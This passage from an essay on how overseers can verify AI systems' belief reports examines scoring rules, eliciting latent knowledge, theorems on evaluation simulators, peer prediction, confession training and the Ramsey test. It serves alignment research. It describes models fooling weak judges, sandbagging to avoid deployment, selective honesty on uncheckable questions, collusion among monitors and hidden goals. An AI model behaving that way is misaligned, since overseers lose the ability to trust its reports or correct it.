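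A doctor could ask the system which treatment it would choose for patients on the second drug. An honest answer would tell her something its past decisions could not, because those decisions are compatible with either choice. For the same reason, she could not check the answer against them. This is a problem for any overseer who hopes to use behaviour to verify reports, because a report adds most where behaviour leaves the question open.

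### Bets do not isolate beliefs either

Without Savage's assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state, many different credences fit the same choices. Take an agent with credences p and utilities u, and choose any other credences q that give every state some probability. Then multiply the utility of consequences in each state s by p(s)/q(s). Since

Σ p(s) u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s)),

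every act f has the same expected utility under both descriptions, and the agent makes the same choices.

Suppose the plant's system bets as if its credences were 0.2 for the sensor, 0.7 for the valve and 0.1 for the pump. It may have those credences and value a point equally whichever part has failed. Or it may consider the three faults equally probable, but value a point at 0.6 if the sensor has failed, 2.1 if the valve has and 0.3 if the pump has. Multiplying each of these values by the probability of one third gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the system would make the same bets in either case. It could easily come to value points unequally if developers gave larger rewards for alarms caused by valves because valve faults cost the plant most. The engineer would then be wrong to infer that the system is 70% confident in a valve fault.

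Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, quotes the decision theorist Edi Karni, who calls the assumption of state-independent utility a convention with no consequences for choice. On one common view, choices reveal beliefs only if the agent can influence which state comes about, and no system can influence which part has already failed. Robert Nau would instead treat probability as a primitive that people reveal through "unsubstantiated verbal reports", which helps little if an overseer turned to bets because she did not trust the reports. Baccelli argues that the problem is less general than this, because it affects some alternatives to expected utility theory less and because choices can identify an agent's beliefs even if the agent cannot influence the state. He still considers the problem an embarrassment for the view that choices reveal beliefs.

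*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that some descriptions that determine the same preferences are not psychologically equivalent, so two descriptions that fit the same choices may describe different states of mind. The difference matters to the engineer because a system with a credence of 0.7 in a valve fault may have noticed something about the valve, whereas one that considers all three faults equally probable gives her no information about which is more likely.

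Some tests, however, require few assumptions about a system's goals. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, think it is hard to justify attributing any specific utility function to a language model, so they look for patterns that should hold whatever the function is. They ask a model how probable it is that a patient has a disease, and in a separate conversation ask what it would do for the same patient. If the model acts on the belief it reports, then among patients with the same reported probability, its decisions should not help predict who is ill. As the reported probability rises, the model should also shift towards actions that are more valuable for patients who are ill.

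If a model fails either test, no agent in a broad class of nearly rational agents could both hold the reported probability and act as the model does. Yamin and colleagues have to assume that utility depends only on the action and the patient's condition. If it could also depend on the prompt, one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model prefers that response to that prompt.

The tests can expose some false reports, but passing them does not confirm that a model that reports 70% believes 70%. A model that acted at random and reported random numbers would pass the first test. A model that overstated every probability but kept the probabilities in the right order would pass both, because some other utility function would make its decisions fit the inflated figures.

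### The comparison with human testimony

Reports can be useful evidence even when they underdetermine a system's beliefs. People also have hidden beliefs and goals, yet it is usually sensible to ask them things. If a technician phones to say that a valve has stuck, the engineer does not first rule out every strange motive he might have. In the worked example, the overseer was right to move from 0.5 to 0.77 without knowing which policy the system followed. But she could do so only because she started with a 0.7 probability that the system was honest, and she has better grounds for such a figure with a technician than with an AI system.

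Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that reductionists require reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that those reasons must not themselves depend on testimony. Non-reductionists say that people may believe what they hear unless they have reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid defended that presumption by arguing that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them, and to have some sense of when not to, but an AI system does not obviously share those tendencies.

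The encyclopedia describes a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which aliens drop a notebook that appears to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt this, but it would seem irrational to believe it. Language models are more familiar than aliens because they learn from human writing, but the case suggests that the presumption in favor of believing a report depends on knowing what sort of speaker made it.

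*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that current language models cannot make assertions because they cannot transmit knowledge as successful assertions do. If so, the usual presumption in favour of believing testimony may not apply to them. Their answers could still have a high likelihood ratio, as a gauge reading does.

One reason to trust people's reports is that their minds are similar to ours. When a colleague says she believes a valve is faulty, an engineer can assume that a belief led to those words, much as it would if the engineer had said them. This assumption is risky with language models, as Levinstein and Herrmann explain in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* using an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A gardener can trim different bushes into identical elephants, although the twigs inside are arranged differently. Similarly, a model can produce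 human-sounding reports by a process quite unlike the one in people.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, identifies two conditions that human speakers usually meet without anyone checking. A statement about oneself must refer to the speaker, and the state it describes must be among its causes. She examined what small language models say about being conscious and searched their training text for the source. The stock wording assistants use to deny being conscious was almost absent from the vast body of text the models learned from first, but common in the small set of example dialogues that came later. When she removed the formatting that marks speakers' turns, the trained models largely returned to their earlier behaviour.

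Such a denial is good evidence about the dialogues, but its likelihood ratio for the absence of consciousness is close to 1. Šekrst draws the same conclusion about trained claims of consciousness. The largest of her models had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system has. Reports about valves are also more promising than reports about consciousness, because no developer can write a dialogue beforehand that fixes what the system will say about tonight's alarm.

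*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) criticizes people for accepting what AI systems say about facts while categorically dismissing what the same systems say about their own inner states. Some difference in treatment is reasonable, since an overseer can check many factual answers but few claims about inner states. Categorical dismissal is harder to defend, because it amounts to claiming that the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, which also requires evidence.

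As a reason to trust reports, a track record carries over from people to AI systems better than similarity of mind does. The engineer can ask the model she will rely on thousands of test questions, which she could hardly do with a technician. Suppose she asks about five old alarms whose causes she knows, and an agreeable system has a 0.5 chance of getting each one right. Five correct answers raise her probability that the policy is honest from 0.7 to 0.99. If the system then answers "valve" tonight, her probability for B rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

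This calculation omits a policy that is honest about questions she can check and agreeable about the rest. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.1 to this selective policy and 0.2 to the agreeable one. Correct answers about old alarms gradually rule out the agreeable policy but are no evidence against the selective one. However many old alarms she tries, her probability that the system is honest cannot rise above 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and the answer "valve" cannot raise B above 1/1.125, about 0.89. To do better, she needs questions that the system wrongly thinks she can't check, such as one about a sealed part that she will open next month. She also has to rebuild some of the record whenever developers retrain the model, because its policy may have changed.

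People also have something to lose by lying. A technician who invents a fault may lose his job and his colleagues' trust, and this deters him because he expects them to find out and cares if they do. Developers can retrain or withdraw a system that lies, but this deters the system only if it has goals that retraining or withdrawal would frustrate, and the engineer does not know its goals. Even a system that wants to avoid withdrawal might have reason to hide a goal that its developers would dislike. Penalties during training, by contrast, can change the system's reporting policy whether or not it cares about them.

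## Whether training can make reports honest

Developers usually can't reward honesty directly when they train a system, because they can't observe what it believes. But they can sometimes observe what the belief is about. If they reward answers that turn out to fit the facts, the system may learn to give its best guess, because it can expect that answer to score highest.

### Scoring a stated credence

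Suppose the plant's system states a probability q that the valve is faulty, and a technician then opens the valve. Under the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, the system's loss is (1 − q)² if the valve is faulty and q² if it is sound. Lower losses are better. If the system's actual credence is 0.7, its expected loss is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero when q = 0.7 and positive otherwise, so the system minimizes its expected loss by stating its actual credence. Stating 0.9 would raise the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.25, and stating 1 would raise it to 0.3. The same algebra works for any credence. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Some natural-looking rules lack the property. If the loss were the distance between q and the outcome, the expected loss would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q =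 1, so the system would do best by claiming to be certain.

This argument assumes that the system cares only about its score. Suppose it also values sounding confident, perhaps because earlier training rewarded that, and gains 0.2q from stating q. It then minimizes (q − 0.7)² + 0.21 − 0.2q, so it reports 0.8 instead of 0.7. A system with a larger stake in what the engineer does next could ignore the score, since the scoring loss can never exceed 1.

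The rule also needs an outcome that someone can check. If nobody can open the valve, a supervisor might record her own verdict instead. Suppose the system is 70% confident that the valve is faulty but gives only a 20% probability to her recording "valve". Its expected loss from reporting q is then 0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8q², which is lowest at q = 0.2. The rule is still proper, but it now elicits the system's credence that she will record "valve".

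Friedl and colleagues point out another difference between scoring an agent and training one. Scoring rules, like some auctions, give an agent whose goals are already fixed a reason to be honest in a particular situation. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, your best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you, but only because the winner really gets the object. Developers, however, want training to produce a system that still answers honestly once it is in use and its answers no longer earn any reward.

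### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a system to be honest about things its trainers can't check. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera feed and a proposed plan and outputs what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People watch the predicted videos and approve the plans that seem to end well. But a plan could end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a camera that someone has tampered with. The predicted video would still look fine, although the predictor could hardly have produced it without representing the tampering somewhere.

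Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a "reporter", another part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on easy cases, where people are confident about what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

At least two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and the plan to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. Both give the same answers in the easy cases. When a convincing fake is on the pedestal, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator scores better in training because it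 reproduces their mistakes.

Including harder training cases whose answers somebody happens to know is an obvious remedy, but it may not be enough. For example, a person could tamper with the vault and label the result herself, and a reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. But training might instead produce a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all hundred software flaws that a human saboteur could have thought of. That reporter would do as well as the translator in training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a system that can explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more resources than training the predictor did.

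These counterexamples only have to be possible, not likely, because Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however training shapes the system. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%.

### The training set-up as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues restate the problem using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, circles stand for features of the world, squares for an agent's decisions and diamonds for its reward. An arrow into a circle or a diamond marks a direct cause, and an arrow into a square marks information the agent has when it decides. Each value a feature can take also has a probability, given the feature's direct causes.

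In one of their examples, an agent judges whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer evaluates its answers. Let Y be whether the code is correct, D the agent's answer, E the engineer's verdict and U the reward. The agent earns 1 point if its answer matches her verdict and 0 otherwise, so arrows run from D and E to U. If she can tell whether the code is correct, an arrow also runs from Y to E. If the code contains a failure too subtle for her to detect, that arrow is missing, and she has to guess from what she can see.

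In these terms, a variable is latent at a decision if no arrow runs from it to that decision. Rewards cannot depend directly on a variable that is latent for the developers. Friedl and colleagues also distinguish the true diagram of the environment from the agent's own model of it, which lets them put their best-guess definition of honesty into symbols. Write Pr_A for probabilities in the agent's model and o for everything the agent observes. The answer y is honest exactly when

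Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = z | o) for every possible value z.

An agent is robustly capable if it follows the best policy for its reward under every shift in the environment, where a shift is a change in how some variables behave. Suppose a weather-reporting system learns that a wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". If its reward depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable system stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements. No real system adapts perfectly to every change, so the theorems describe an ideal that capable systems may approach.

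### When honest and truthful answers coincide

Theorem 4.1 is the encouraging result. If the agent's observations always determine the answer to a question, then above some level of capability, the agent's best guess is always correct and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent can do nearly as well as possible under every shift only if its causal model is nearly right. Let δ be the largest amount by which the agent's expected reward ever falls short of the best policy's. Friedl and colleagues show that the agent's probability for each answer, given what it observes, is within Cδ of the true probability, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. Since the observations determine the correct answer, its true probability is 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − Cδ.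 If Cδ is below one half, the agent considers the correct answer more probable than any other.

Whether this helps an overseer depends on whether the available information settles the question. A piece of code and its specification may be enough to determine whether the code is correct, but a plant's readings may not be enough to identify a fault. A stuck valve and a worn pump can produce the same pressure trace, and then even an agent with a perfect model will sometimes guess wrong. Rewarding true answers can still encourage honesty in such cases. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who has to rely on linesmen and is rewarded for every call that an infallible video review confirms. His best policy is to call whatever he thinks most likely, although some of his honest calls will be wrong.

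The theorem also requires that the agent's answer not influence anything else that determines the agent's reward. This condition fails if an evaluator reads the answer before forming her own view and is persuaded by it. So the theorem gives no reason to trust a system that has learned to argue well for false answers.

### Evaluators who make mistakes

Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators whose mistakes follow a pattern. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

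Suppose the engineer tends to approve code with a certain timing bug. The agent finds the bug and is 95% confident that the code is faulty, but it is also 90% confident that she will approve it. The answer "correct" then has an expected reward of 0.9, and "faulty" has 0.1. A robustly capable agent by definition gives the answer with the higher expected reward, so it dishonestly answers "correct".

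Random mistakes by evaluators do much less harm than a misconception they share. If the engineer has no such blind spot but gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, whether or not the code is faulty, the probability that she marks this code faulty is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and the system still does best by reporting honestly.

The word "every" in the theorem comes from assuming perfect optimization. A real system may encounter the timing bug so rarely in training that it never learns how the engineer reacts to it, and it loses very little reward if it keeps giving honest answers. The more thoroughly developers train a system on flawed verdicts, the less they can count on those honest answers.

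### Perfect feedback in training

Using only training cases where the evaluator is always right may not solve the problem. By Theorem 5.2, the training strategy may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the evaluator would make mistakes under conditions outside training and the strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training cases.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two agents, one that aims to give the true answer and one that aims to match the evaluator's verdict. The verdict is always true in training, so both goals lead to the same answers and both agents earn the maximum reward. Outside training, the evaluator is wrong in at least one case, and the second agent gives her wrong answer even though it knows that answer is wrong. A strategy that may produce any agent with a perfect training score may therefore produce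 the second agent. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, because the system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference. The appendix calls a strategy indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", the training algorithm may output either. The proof is mainly useful for identifying what developers would need to know before they could be certain of getting an honest system.

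### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but it gives no way to estimate how likely that is. It would hold even if the chance were one in a million.

Real training algorithms tend to find some solutions more readily than others, even when the training scores are equally good, so they are not indifferent in the ordinary sense of the word either. The paper's abstract states, without mentioning this, that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem is narrower than that, because it would not apply if developers could prove that their algorithm favours honest agents, even if the algorithm used only behaviour.

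It is hard to say whether training favours a human simulator or a direct translator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, whereas the translator only has to specify what each human concept corresponds to inside the predictor, so penalizing complexity might favour the translator. But Christiano and colleagues note that the translator may grow along with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the human model, so the simulator would be simpler if the predictor were large enough.

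They had more hope for penalizing computation, because a translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached, while a simulator has to work through a human's reasoning from the start. This helps only if that reasoning is hard in the training cases, and they could not settle whether cleverly chosen cases would make it hard enough. They also considered comparing answers across cases. If a reporter mentions tampering when a ripped screen reveals it, but not in an almost identical case where the screen stays intact, it is probably simulating a human. A more sophisticated simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent, though this might take much more computation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal: looking for signs that the reporter's internal activity helps predict what people will believe.

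The theorem also does not rule out feedback that depends on a system's internal states as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues recommend research on such feedback. How well anyone can read those states is a separate, large question.

### Mismatched world models

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide up the world in the same way. Every question names a variable in the agent's model. This assumption makes the impossibility result more striking, since the problem arises even when everyone shares the same concepts. It also makes Theorem 4.1 less reassuring, because a very capable system may not share the developers' concepts.

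Christiano and colleagues call the general difficulty ontology mismatch. In a mild case, the predictor records what is at every point in space, while a person wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The reporter can find the points where the diamond is and check which description fits. The reporter's task would be harder if the predictor had no obvious counterpart for the things people ask about. For example, the plant's system might predict every reading from vibration patterns across the whole building, without any variable that corresponds to "the valve is faulty".

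One speculative way around this is to have people adopt the machine's model of the world. Developers would search for the changes to human understanding that most improve people's predictions, and people would use the improved understanding to answer the training questions. But the best predictive model might not include the concepts of diamonds and robbers, in which case people who adopted it would predict the video very well but not know how to label it.

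Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the machine's concepts are neither more detailed nor more abstract than human ones and might not look like concepts at all. In 2021 they thought large language models might already do some of their thinking this way. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in the agent's model of the world. Their definition of honesty compares the probabilities the agent assigns to possible answers, and it would have none for such a variable.

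### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, proposes building a system that has no goals and therefore no motive to lie. Their organization, LawZero, calls the design Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true, given the evidence. The predictor can forecast that a person will lie, or that an action will cause harm, without having either as a goal.

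The predictor should stay disinterested because the consequences of its answers would play no part in its training. Developers would correct it for inconsistencies in its probabilities, but would never use the results of its deployed answers to train it or to select its successors. If an alarming forecast led the engineer to shut down a line, the shutdown would not feed back into training. Any planning the system needed would happen in separate code that people could inspect, and the predictor would act as a check on it.

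If this works, it provides the kind of system that the argument for the Brier score assumed, one with no goals beyond accurate forecasts. Bengio and colleagues describe their arguments for accuracy and safety as semi-formal. The design doesn't remove the ambiguity behind Theorem 5.2. A predictor without any goals could still learn to predict what an expert would write about the valve instead of whether the valve is faulty, if the two always agreed in its data. Friedl and colleagues state that their results apply to systems like Scientist AI, although such systems are not agents in the usual sense.

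### Peer prediction

An overseer could check answers against other answers instead of against the facts. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, introduces this idea with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is four, because going around the large circle adds a turn, but most people answer three. The puzzle appeared on the 1982 SAT, an American college admissions test, and the people who set it got it wrong.

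An overseer who can't solve the puzzle could also ask everyone to predict what a typical person will answer. Someone who knows that the answer is four may well predict that others will say three, but someone who thinks it is three will not expect anyone to say four. The overseer could then look for people who predict others better than others predict them. The idea is that people with more information can simulate those with less, but not the reverse.

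This method identifies experts only if everyone answers honestly. If the overseer rewards people for predicting others and for being hard to predict, people can make careful predictions and answer the puzzle itself at random. Qiu and colleagues' improved version drops the separate predictions. Instead, a third model sees one system's answer and estimates what another system will answer. The third model and the first system each get a higher reward when these estimates are more accurate. A system with useful information can then gain by disclosing it, since this helps the third model predict other systems that have the same information.

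A system loses the reward for reporting information that no other system has. If only one of several monitoring systems receives the vibration readings from the pump, and it knows this, reporting them will not help anyone predict what the others report. Yet this is the sort of knowledge an overseer most wants to elicit. The systems could also collude. If they all repeat the latest entry in the maintenance log, the third model can predict every report perfectly, whatever is wrong with the plant. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group, possibly including people, so that no system can be sure it is the only one to know something and collusion is harder to organize. They regard these measures as heuristics and list preventing collusion as an open problem.

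### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI has tested a way to reward honesty separately from the other qualities developers want. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a model first answers a user normally, and developers reward the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. They then prompt the model for a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task can therefore earn a reward for admitting it without losing any reward it got by cheating.

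OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, for example about ambiguous instructions.

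Another experiment bears more directly on Theorem 5.1, because OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge whose mistakes the model could learn. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge became less accurate at spotting failures in the model's answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they grew more accurate over training, until the model was admitting nearly all of its failures.

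*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the judge's weakness might matter less for confessions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. Faking it then has the higher expected reward. If the model later denies cheating, it may again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but an honest confession is easy to write and verify, since the model can point to the trick it used. If the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying.

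This argument is good when misbehaviour leaves evidence, but it depends on the judge accepting honest confessions more often than false denials. If the judge accepted 90% of honest confessions but 95% of false denials, training would favour denial, as Theorem 5.1 implies. Confession training still needs an evaluator that is usually right, though the evaluator now judges whether a particular admission is accurate instead of whether the work is good.

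Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but made it much more likely to state that misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective when it had misbehaved. The exception was a test for sandbagging, where confessions seemed to get worse. In this test, the model learns that developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to stay below the threshold. A judge can see from the transcript that an answer is wrong, but may not be able to tell why the model gave it.

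*Spilling the Beans*, a paper on a similar method, offers some evidence that admissions can extend beyond what training covered. It fine-tuned models on short conversations in which the model sometimes makes a factual mistake and then admits it when asked. The paper reports that the trained models also tended to admit to hidden objectives when researchers questioned them after quite different tasks. Theorem 5.2 allows this kind of generalization from easy questions to harder ones but does not guarantee it. However, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that models trained this way make more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training conversations. OpenAI has also trained agents to flag their own misbehaviour as it happens, using demonstrations from 45 artificial environments.

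In all this work, researchers could check whether an admission was true because they could inspect what the model had done or had set up the hidden objective themselves. If the plant's system confessed to copying its answer from the maintenance log, a judge could likewise check by looking for the entry. But if it confessed to answering "the pump" to please a supervisor while thinking the valve was more likely, the transcript might contain nothing to check the confession against.

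## Reported conditional beliefs: the Ramsey test and Gärdenfors's theorem

Even with an honest report of what the system believes, the engineer can't tell how it will respond to new evidence. Suppose two systems both accept that the sensor and the pump are sound, and therefore that the valve is faulty. Each then learns that the fault is in the sensor or the pump. A system that trusted the pump's pressure trace more than the sensor's self-test will blame the sensor, and one that trusted the self-test more will blame the pump. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, use an abstract case of this kind to show that two agents can accept the same sentences and still revise them differently.

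The engineer can find out which kind of system she has by asking, "If it's the sensor or the pump, which is it?" The answer is a conditional report. These reports are useful, but the most natural way to store them leads to a contradiction.

### Ramsey's footnote

The standard account of what a conditional report expresses comes from a footnote that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929. Ramsey said that when two people argue about whether q will be true if p is, and both are unsure whether p is true, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. He thought that for someone certain that p was false, the question would lose its meaning, except as a question about what follows from particular laws or hypotheses.

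Robert Stalnaker extended the idea in 1968 to suppositions that conflict with what one believes. As Lindström explains in *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, Stalnaker's procedure is to add the "if" part to one's beliefs, make whatever adjustments consistency requires, and see whether the "then" part is now among them. This is the modern Ramsey test. Write K for a belief set, K\*A for the result of revising it by A, and A > B for "if A, then B". The test is then:

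K contains A > B exactly when K\*A contains B.

Suppose the system accepts that either the sensor or the valve is faulty, and the engineer asks what is wrong if the sensor is sound. Adding "the sensor is sound" to the system's beliefs implies that the valve is faulty, so the system should accept "if the sensor is not faulty, the valve is".

The test does not apply well to conditionals about how events would have gone. In Lindström's example, a detective investigating a murder may accept "if the butler did not do it, the gardener did", because only those two had a key, without accepting "if the butler had not done it, the gardener would have". An engineer who wants to know how a system would change its mind should therefore ask "If the sensor isn't faulty, what is?" rather than "If the sensor hadn't failed, what would have?"

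### The AGM postulates

The test refers to revision, so it needs an account of how revision works. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the most influential one in 1985, and logicians call it AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, while Gärdenfors had been working on the connection between belief change and conditionals. Four of their postulates matter here:

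- Closure: K\*A contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: K\*A contains A.
- Consistency: if A does not contradict itself, K\*A is consistent.
- Preservation: if A is compatible with K, K\*A contains everything in K.

The idea behind Preservation is that an agent should not give up beliefs without a reason. If the system accepts "sensor or valve" and then learns that the alarm went off at 2 a.m., it has no reason to give up that belief. Under a further postulate, the agent may add only what follows from its old beliefs together with the new sentence, so revision by compatible information is the same as expansion.

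Adam Grove modelled revision under these postulates by having the agent rank all the possibilities by plausibility and believe whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. When the agent learns A, it discards the possibilities in which A is false and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible of the rest. For example, a system that ranks a sensor fault first, a valve fault second and a pump fault third believes the sensor is faulty. If it learns that the sensor is sound, it will believe the valve is faulty. Friedman and Halpern explain that every way of revising beliefs that satisfies the AGM postulates corresponds to a set of such rankings, one for each belief set.

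### Larger belief sets must give larger results

If conditionals can belong to belief sets, the Ramsey test has a surprising consequence. Suppose K contains everything in a smaller belief set G, and revising G by A would lead to B. By the Ramsey test, G contains A > B. Since K contains everything in G, it also contains A > B. By the Ramsey test again, revising K by A would lead to B. Therefore:

if K contains G, then K\*A contains G\*A.

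Logicians call this property monotonicity. It follows from the Ramsey test and the assumption that a conditional is a sentence like any other, which an agent keeps when its belief set grows, so the argument doesn't need any AGM postulate.

Monotonicity looks wrong, because new information often undermines a conclusion. In Lindström's example, someone accepts "if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak tree will still stand". He then learns that the tree has termites. This may not contradict anything he believed about the tree or the weather, but he will probably stop accepting the conditional.

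### Gärdenfors's theorem

Gärdenfors published his theorem in *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (1986). The theorem states that an agent can satisfy both the Ramsey test and the four postulates only if its possible states of belief are very limited. The proof below adapts a version from Lindström and Rabinowicz's *Extending Dynamic Doxastic Logic* (1997).

Suppose the system accepts that the alarm has exactly one cause but has no view about which. Consider three belief sets it could reach by expansion:

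- G, if it adds "sensor or valve".
- H, if it adds "sensor or pump".
- K, if it adds "sensor".

"Sensor" implies both "sensor or valve" and "sensor or pump", so K contains everything in G and everything in H. Now suppose the system revises each of K, G and H by "valve or pump".

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| G\*(valve or pump) contains "sensor or valve" and "exactly one cause" | Preservation, since G allows for a valve fault |
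| It also contains "valve or pump" | Success |
| It therefore contains "valve", the only single cause that fits | Closure |
| G contains "if valve or pump, then valve" and "if valve or pump, then exactly one cause" | Ramsey test |
| H contains "if valve or pump, then pump" | The same reasoning, with valve and pump exchanged |
| K contains all three conditionals | K contains G and H |
| K\*(valve or pump) contains "valve", "pump" and "exactly one cause" | Ramsey test |
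| K\*(valve or pump) is inconsistent | Two faults cannot both be the only cause |
| K\*(valve or pump) is consistent | Consistency, since "valve or pump" does not contradict itself |

The last two lines contradict each other, so no system can meet all these conditions. The system cannot avoid the contradiction by giving up the single-cause assumption when it revises K, because G contains the conditional "if the fault were in the valve or the pump, there would still be exactly one cause", and that conditional also carries over to K.

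The proof also assumes that the system could be in any of the three states, and that the test and the postulates would apply to it in each, which is hard to deny for a system that learns about faults. An agent avoids the theorem if it never leaves three mutually exclusive possibilities open at once. The theorem is called a triviality result because only an agent too simple to be of interest escapes it. Anyone without an opinion on two unrelated questions already leaves four possibilities open. In Lindström's version, someone has no idea whether it is raining in Uppsala or snowing in Lund, and the contradiction comes from comparing what he would conclude from "not both" after learning about the rain, about the snow, or about both.

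### What a system with a ranking would do

A system that ranks possibilities never has to conclude that both the valve and the pump are faulty.

| The system accepts | Most plausible causes | On learning "valve or pump", it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| "sensor or valve" | Sensor and valve, equally | "valve" |
| "sensor or pump" | Sensor and pump, equally | "pump" |
| "sensor" | Sensor alone | Whichever of valve and pump it ranks higher, or neither if they are level |

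Once the system accepts "sensor", its belief that there is a single cause excludes both the valve and the pump. Its conclusion from "valve or pump" would then depend on which of the excluded possibilities it finds more plausible, and its beliefs about the plant do not determine that.

AGM makes revision a function of the belief set and the new sentence. If the belief set contains only sentences about the plant, every system that accepts "sensor" and nothing else must draw the same conclusion from "valve or pump". When the system learns "sensor", it must therefore give up at least one of the conditionals accepted in G and H, even though "sensor" is compatible with both.

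Friedman and Halpern object to this assumption. They think revision should depend on the agent's whole state of mind, including how strongly it holds each belief. A system that first excluded the pump, and then learned that the sensor was faulty, might still rank the valve above the pump. A system that first excluded the valve might rank the pump above the valve. The two systems would accept the same sentences about the plant, but each would accept a conditional that the other does not.

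### Conditionals without truth values

Isaac Levi avoids the contradiction by keeping conditionals out of belief sets. According to Lindström, Levi holds that conditionals are neither true nor false, so nobody can believe them the way one believes that a valve is faulty. The Ramsey test still determines when an agent should accept a conditional, but accepting it no longer means adding it to the belief set. K can then contain all of G's sentences about the plant without inheriting any of G's conditionals, so monotonicity does not follow, and the four postulates remain unchanged.

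This fits the fact that no inspection can test "if it is not the sensor, it is the valve" once the sensor proves faulty. Ramsey wrote that if p turns out false, the two people's degrees of belief in q given p are void. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces to this remark the more moderate view that a conditional has a third value, neither true nor false, when its "if" part is false.

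Lindström points out that Levi's version of the Ramsey test offers no way to evaluate a conditional that contains another conditional. Suppose the engineer says, "If the valve is to blame if the sensor isn't, we should order valve parts tonight." To apply the test, she would add the inner conditional to her beliefs and see what follows, but if a conditional cannot be a belief, she has nothing to add. This limitation is probably tolerable for an overseer, who can usually ask a simpler question instead.

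### Conditionals whose meaning depends on the speaker

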